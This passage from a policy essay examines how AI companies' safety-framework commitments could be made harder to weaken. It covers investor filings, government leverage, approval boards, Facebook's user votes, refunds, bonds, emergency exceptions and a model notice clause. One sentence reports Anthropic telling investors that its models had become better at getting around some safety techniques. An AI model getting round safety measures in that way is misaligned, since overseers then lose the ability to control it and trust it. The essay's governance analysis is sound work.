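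This structure also protects the company from investors who want it to take more risks, and the trust could in principle represent people who have no other say in the company's decisions. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat a board with a public mission. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on certain matters, so they may be able to overrule the trust without such a threat.

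Listing has at least given the public more information. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology, and said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so Anthropic has more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in a blog post. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors it would not slow down alone, but a month later it announced a pause of at least six weeks. A prospectus is therefore an unreliable guide to what the company will do, since Anthropic was more cautious than it had suggested.

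Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic discusses these dangers only as risks to itself, and proposes that it also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else. Securities law also doesn't clearly require companies to give notice when they change a safety framework. American companies must disclose an amendment to their senior executives' code of ethics within four business days, but no such deadline applies specifically to a safety framework.

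### Governments

A government can act for people who aren't customers, as a buyer as well as a lawmaker. A health ministry could write an AI company's testing promises into its contract, require 90 days' notice of any change, and reserve the right to cancel with a refund. Every user of the model would then benefit from the tests. But even a large government contract can be a small share of an AI company's revenue. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or about four days' revenue at the company's early 2026 rate.

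Governments have much more leverage when a company needs their permission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to restructure. They agreed that October, with conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can require new safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

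These conditions are stronger than a safety framework, because the committee could still stop a release even if OpenAI loosened the framework by its own procedure. However, at the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so the committee may not be very independent. The attorneys general can also relax the conditions they agreed to. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general could set conditions only because OpenAI had been a charity, and most AI companies never need such approval.

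Advance notice rarely gives lawmakers enough time to pass a law. California's legislature took most of 2025 to pass SB 53. But in 90 days, legislators could hold a hearing, question the company's executives and perhaps threaten a law, which might make the company reconsider. Legislators are less likely to do this if the head of the government opposes regulation, and Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the AI leaders' calls for it in September.

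A government can also use its power to weaken a commitment. In the dispute that led to the ChatGPT boycott, Anthropic kept its limits on military use, lost its federal business, and was designated a supply-chain risk by the Pentagon. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

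The Pentagon's threat to leave was believable, and the Pentagon could also impose a penalty that no ordinary customer could. If governments have the most power to punish a company for changing its safety promises, they can use the same power to punish it for keeping them. Public notice may help, because a government that wants a limit removed has to make its case while journalists and employees are watching.

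### What each group could do with a notice

| Group | Information | Cost of leaving | Leverage | Interest in public safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Mostly news and company announcements | Low for most | Small, unless many act together | Tiny personal stake; some act on principle |
| Business customers | Better, if their lawyers read notices | High, unless they have a second supplier | Large for the biggest | Mainly their own reliability and liability |
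| Employees | Often the best, though companies keep some work secret | Unvested shares, and sometimes their freedom to speak | Very large if many specialists act together | Mixed, since many care about safety and own shares |
| Investors | Securities filings and company reports | Low, but index funds can't sell in protest | Small at a rich company that its founders control | Low, except for those who own a little of everything |
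| Governments | Can demand documents by law | Low to moderate, depending on how much they rely on the model | The largest | Part of their job, but they have rival aims |

No single group has the best information, the most leverage and a reliable interest in public safety, so the groups would have to work together. Suppose a company announces that in 90 days it will replace outside tests for biological weapons risks with its own. An employee who knows the internal tests are worse could report this to the attorney general. A journalist could explain the change to customers, and a hospital could tell the company that it is reviewing its contract. Each action would strengthen the others, but the employee would have to speak first because outsiders couldn't compare the tests.

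Public-interest groups can help coordinate action for people at risk who are not customers. Pi and colleagues found that these groups often act for whole populations when a harm is spread too thinly for any one victim to challenge it. They can file complaints and run campaigns, but they usually have no business of their own to withdraw from the company.

People in other countries have the least protection. A farmer in Kenya could die in an epidemic that began with an American company's model, even if he has never used the model, can't vote in American elections and owns no shares in the company. His government could protest, but it may have little power over the company. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, did not comply even with fines under the EU's data protection law. Pi and colleagues attribute this to its having no office or assets in the EU.

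## Stronger forms of the promise

A company could protect people who have no leverage over it by giving somebody else the power to block or penalise changes to its safety framework. Legal scholars have worked out versions of this idea for credit cards and other consumer contracts, and Facebook once gave its users a vote on its terms.

### A third party with a veto

Bar-Gill and Davis (2010) note in *Empty Promises* that some contract changes help both sides, while others raise the seller's profit at customers' expense. Customers underestimate the risk of harmful changes, so they don't ask for protection against them. Bar-Gill and Davis argue that even if customers did ask, none of the usual protections (customer assent, court review and the seller's reputation) would be adequate.

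A customer can "assent" to a change by using a service after receiving an email they never opened. Courts act only when somebody sues, and a customer can rarely show a loss from a cancelled safety test. Reputational pressure depends on people learning what changed, and Zhu found that AI companies did not fully announce about 64% of the material changes to their safety frameworks.

Scholars disagree about whether companies should need customers' real consent to change a contract. Becher and Benoliel (2021), in *Sneak in Contracts*, call for greater transparency and think that getting every customer's consent to a change would cost too much. In her review for Jotwell, Keren replied that companies have used their power to change contracts to add bans on class actions. Customers who can no longer bring a class action can do little with better information about the next change.

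Bar-Gill and Davis propose getting consent from one expert body in place of millions of customers. They call it a change approval board, and it would work like this:

1. The customer and the company add the board to their contract as a third party.
2. When the company wants to change a term, it asks the board for consent.
3. The board applies its own policy on which changes are acceptable, and agrees or refuses.
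4. If the board refuses, the old term stays in force, because a contract can change only if all its parties agree.

They imagine several boards competing for customers. According to NYU Law's summary of their BusinessWeek article, a cautious cardholder could pay a higher interest rate for a contract with a strict board, while others could choose a lenient board and a lower rate. A government agency could also appoint a board, but private boards would need no new law.

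This market would work badly for safety commitments, because a company runs one set of dangerous-capability tests for all its customers. If one customer had a strict board, that board could veto a change for every customer, so the company would probably offer only lenient boards. Customers might not mind, since lenient boards would be cheaper and most of the risk falls on other people. A safety framework therefore needs a single board for the whole company, and customers shouldn't be the only ones who choose it.

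### Who pays the board

If the company pays the board and can replace it, the board has a reason to approve whatever the company wants. *A "Fair Contracts" Approval Mechanism* (Becher, 2009) discusses this problem for a similar body that would certify whole contracts as fair. Becher leans towards government funding, though he sees advantages in a nonprofit and in charging companies a fee. Sellers would avoid the body, or consumers would ignore it, if it was too friendly to the other side.

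Becher would also make the body compensate people for every mistaken approval, even if it had not been careless. The Good Housekeeping Institute, which tests products for an American magazine, does something similar. If a product with its seal proves defective within two years, the institute replaces it or refunds the price, so it has a financial reason to test properly. It turned down about 15% of the products companies submitted. But no approval board could compensate the victims of an epidemic, so liability would give a safety board less reason to be careful.

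Perhaps few companies would volunteer. Israel set up a tribunal that could approve standard contracts in advance, which made them nearly immune from challenge in court for five years. Companies made little use of it, and most of those that won approval did not mention it on the contract. They evidently didn't expect customers to reward them for being approved.

Anthropic's independence rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would also suit such a board. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They can criticise Anthropic in public, but they can't block a change. To give a board both independence and a veto, the company could pay several years' fees in advance and give up the right to dismiss the board during that time.

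*Consumer Agents* (2026) makes a more general case for third parties. It argues that before policymakers default to regulating the business directly, they should consider which existing or new market actors could help consumers. For AI safety, the third party would also have to help people who aren't consumers of the product.

### Facebook's votes

Facebook tried giving the veto to users themselves. In early 2009 it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left. Users protested, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, was preparing a complaint to the FTC. Facebook restored the old terms and asked for comments on new ones (EPIC, *Facebook Seeks Vote on Site Governance*, 2009).

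Facebook (2009) promised that users could comment on future policy changes and vote on any change that drew enough comments, a threshold it later set at 7,000. The result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users voted. Product decisions were exempt.

| Vote | Active users | Turnout | Voted for Facebook's proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | 0.32% | 74% | Adopted it |
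| June 2012 | More than 900 million | 0.04% | 13% | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | About 1.06 billion | 0.06% | 12% | Adopted it, ending the votes |

Turnout never came near the threshold. In 2009 the vote went the way Facebook wanted, and it waived the threshold and accepted the result. In 2012 users twice voted against Facebook's proposals by about seven to one, and it treated both results as advisory. The second proposal abolished voting. In that vote, 589,141 of the 668,872 people who took part chose to keep the existing policies (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*), but Facebook put the new ones into effect the next day.

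Facebook had reasons for giving up on the system. Schrage, a Facebook vice president, wrote that the company had told users about the last vote by email and in their news feeds, and that less than 1% had responded. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) reports that he had argued the comment rule produced floods of low-quality comments, and campaigners had indeed used copied messages to reach 7,000 comments. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage also pointed out that Facebook now answered to American and Irish regulators. And it is hard to argue that a self-selected 0.06% of users should decide for a billion.

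But the design made a low turnout likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) estimated that it took an hour just to work out how the old and new documents differed. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook*, analysed 5,269 comments from the weeks around the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. Some users found the email notice in a spam folder after voting had closed. Facebook had also cut some comment periods from thirty days to seven or fourteen. Users had to accept or reject each package whole, and the last package combined the end of voting with new message filters and a change to how Facebook used Instagram data.

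The threshold also became harder to meet as Facebook grew. Thirty percent of users meant about 60 million people in 2009 and 318 million by the end of 2012, roughly the population of the United States. Anyone who didn't vote in effect supported the company. But if changes had instead failed unless 30% of users voted, Facebook could never have changed its terms again.

A better design might ask a few hundred randomly chosen users to spend a paid day on each major change. That would remove the turnout problem and give participants time to understand the proposal. Engelmann and colleagues also suggest having several third parties explain the choice, so that the company doesn't control how people see it. For a safety framework, the sample should include people who don't use the product. The company would also have to limit its own power to change the rule later, which Facebook did not do.

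### Waiting periods and redlines

People are more likely to hear of a change in time if the waiting period also covers changes to the notice rule itself. Unity's promise to honour old terms had no such protection.

A company could make the rule riskier to ignore by putting it in its customer terms, so that a missed notice would be a breach of contract. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its framework. Reviewers could easily check the date of a notice, but they might not report a breach until months after it happened.

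A company could also get around the rule by giving notice constantly. If it announced every quarter that it might loosen its testing rules, then whenever it wanted to loosen them, ninety days would already have passed since an earlier notice. Notices should therefore expire if the company doesn't make the change within, say, thirty days after the waiting period ends.

A redline helps people understand what is changing, especially if the company also explains why it is making each change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, as Zhu proposes. But the company might describe a weakening as a clarification, so someone else should check its descriptions.

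### Refunds and bonds

Customers have to claim refunds, but automatic payments would deter the company even if nobody read the notice. Suppose a company with a million subscribers would gain $10 million a year by weakening a commitment. If it had promised to take $1 a month off every subscription while the weaker rule applied, the discount would cost it $12 million a year, so it would do better to keep the commitment. The company could offset the discount by raising its prices by $1 a month, so the promise would also have to fix prices, at least for existing subscribers.

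A bond is a sum that the company deposits with a third party and loses if it breaks its promise. It adds to whatever the company would lose from departing customers. In the earlier notation, M is the company's yearly profit, G its yearly gain from backsliding and x the share of profit that leaves. If the company forfeits a bond B once, and the interest rate is r, the promise holds if

B ≥ (G − xM) / r.

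In the earlier failing case, M was $100 million, G was $10 million and x was 2.4%. At an interest rate of 5%, the bond would have to be at least ($10 million − $2.4 million) / 0.05 = $152 million, more than a year's profit. A company might post that much to back a promise to run certain tests, but it could hardly post enough to back a promise to pause if pausing might cost it tens of billions of dollars.

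The company must also be unable to negotiate its way out of forfeiting the bond. If the bond would go to one charity, the company could offer the charity half the money to declare that nothing had been weakened. Dividing the bond among many recipients makes such a deal harder to arrange, but they would all have a reason to call every change a weakening. So someone who doesn't receive the money should judge the change.

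### Customers' contracts, trustees and rivals

A large customer can write the supplier's safety framework into its contract. A bank's contract, for example, could name the version in force on the day of signing and let the bank cancel with a refund if the supplier stopped following it. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But if the contract refers to the framework "as amended from time to time", the supplier can still weaken the promise by editing the framework on its website. The bank might also give up the clause in return for a discount.

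An independent trustee is less likely to sell its consent, and could act for people who can't leave. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the framework. The company could turn this into a veto by requiring the trust's consent. The trustees would still depend on the company for most of their information, and might defer to executives they know and trust. The veto would also be only as secure as the rules for replacing the trustees and changing their powers.

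Promises conditional on rivals' conduct reduce the gain from backsliding, because a company that keeps its word doesn't fall behind. Besides its two conditional promises to delay, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if the rival adopts one that is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. This promise is weaker and doesn't necessarily require Anthropic to delay a model. Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions of all three promises are met.

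A public trigger would be easier to check. For example, a company could promise to submit to outside testing once two of three named rivals had signed the same text. The duty would end ninety days after either of those rivals withdrew. However, each company might wait for the others to sign first. The subscribers who sued in September 2026 also objected to competitors restraining themselves together, which this promise would involve.

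### The case for flexibility

All these devices make promises harder to change, including bad ones. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its danger tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were also too rigid. A company that must keep running an obsolete test wastes researchers' time and may reassure the public with a meaningless result. Bar-Gill and Davis similarly doubted that Congress could identify bad credit card terms once and for all, since a term's fairness can change with the economy.

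Strict rules may also lead companies to make fewer promises, or vaguer ones, if they expect to be penalized for every correction. But companies may have other reasons to accept strict rules. Tierney, in *Contract Design in the Shadow of Regulation*, suggests that companies sometimes adopt good terms that customers ignore so that they can use them to lobby against new laws. An AI company might accept an approval board for the same reason, but it might then want to get rid of the board once lawmakers had lost interest.

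It seems reasonable to apply the strictest rules to promises about procedure and leave companies more freedom over substance. A company in 2026 can rarely predict which biology test will be best in 2028, but it can know that it should explain a new test before replacing the old one. Some promises about substance, such as having outsiders test a model before release, also deserve protection because companies are most tempted to drop them under pressure.

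Emergencies are harder to plan for. Suppose a new disease is spreading and an AI company's safeguards block vaccine researchers from asking urgent questions. The company should be able to relax those safeguards for verified laboratories that day. An outside reviewer could then examine the decision, receiving the evidence within a week and commenting publicly within thirty days, the same timetable Anthropic uses for reviews of its Risk Reports. If the reviewer found no emergency, the company would have to restore the safeguards and offer refunds.

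A company could abuse this exception by calling a rival's launch an emergency, or by renewing the exception every month. It could also release a new model under the exception, then let the exception lapse once the release had served its purpose. The damage might be permanent if the model was open-weight. An emergency exception should therefore not cover commercial pressure or new releases, and should not be renewable.

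### A model clause

A company could put the following clause in both its safety framework and its customer terms:

> We will publish every material change to our safety framework, including new interpretations and exceptions, and email it to customers at least 90 days before it takes effect. If we do not make the change within 30 days after the notice period ends, the notice expires. Each notice will show the old and new wording, give our reasons, and state whether the change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Until a change takes effect, we will follow the old wording, including for new models. An independent reviewer, whom we have paid in advance and cannot dismiss during a three-year term, will publish a judgment of each change within 30 days. If the reviewer finds that we have weakened or broken a commitment, customers may cancel within 90 days and recover unused fees. In an emergency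 that threatens people's lives or health, we may act at once and will publish an account the same day. This exception lasts 30 days, and we may not renew it, use it to release a new model, or invoke it because of competition. These terms also apply to any change we make to them.

Suppose a company has promised to give every model a quiz of 200 questions about laboratory work. Even its weakest models now score above 95%, so the quiz no longer shows which are dangerous. On 1 March, the company announces that it will replace the quiz with a harder test based on real experiments. An outside scientist points out that the new test omits toxins, and the company adds them. By 31 March the reviewer has found that the change does not weaken the commitment, so the company owes no refunds. The new test formally replaces the quiz on 30 May. Until then the company runs both tests, which costs some money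 but lets it use the better one in the meantime.

Now suppose a company has promised six weeks of outside testing before each release. It expects a rival to launch on 1 July. On 1 June, it would like to replace the outside tests with a week of internal tests and launch on 8 June. Under the clause, the new rule can't take effect until 30 August. But if the outside testers start on 1 June, they will finish on 13 July, so the company can launch almost seven weeks earlier by keeping its promise than by changing it.

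The company could also break the clause and launch on 8 June. If it has a million subscribers with an average of $120 in unused fees, and 10% of them claim refunds, it will pay $12 million. That won't deter the company if beating its rival is worth $50 million. A $40 million bond would raise the cost to $52 million, but the company would have to post the bond before knowing when its rival would launch.
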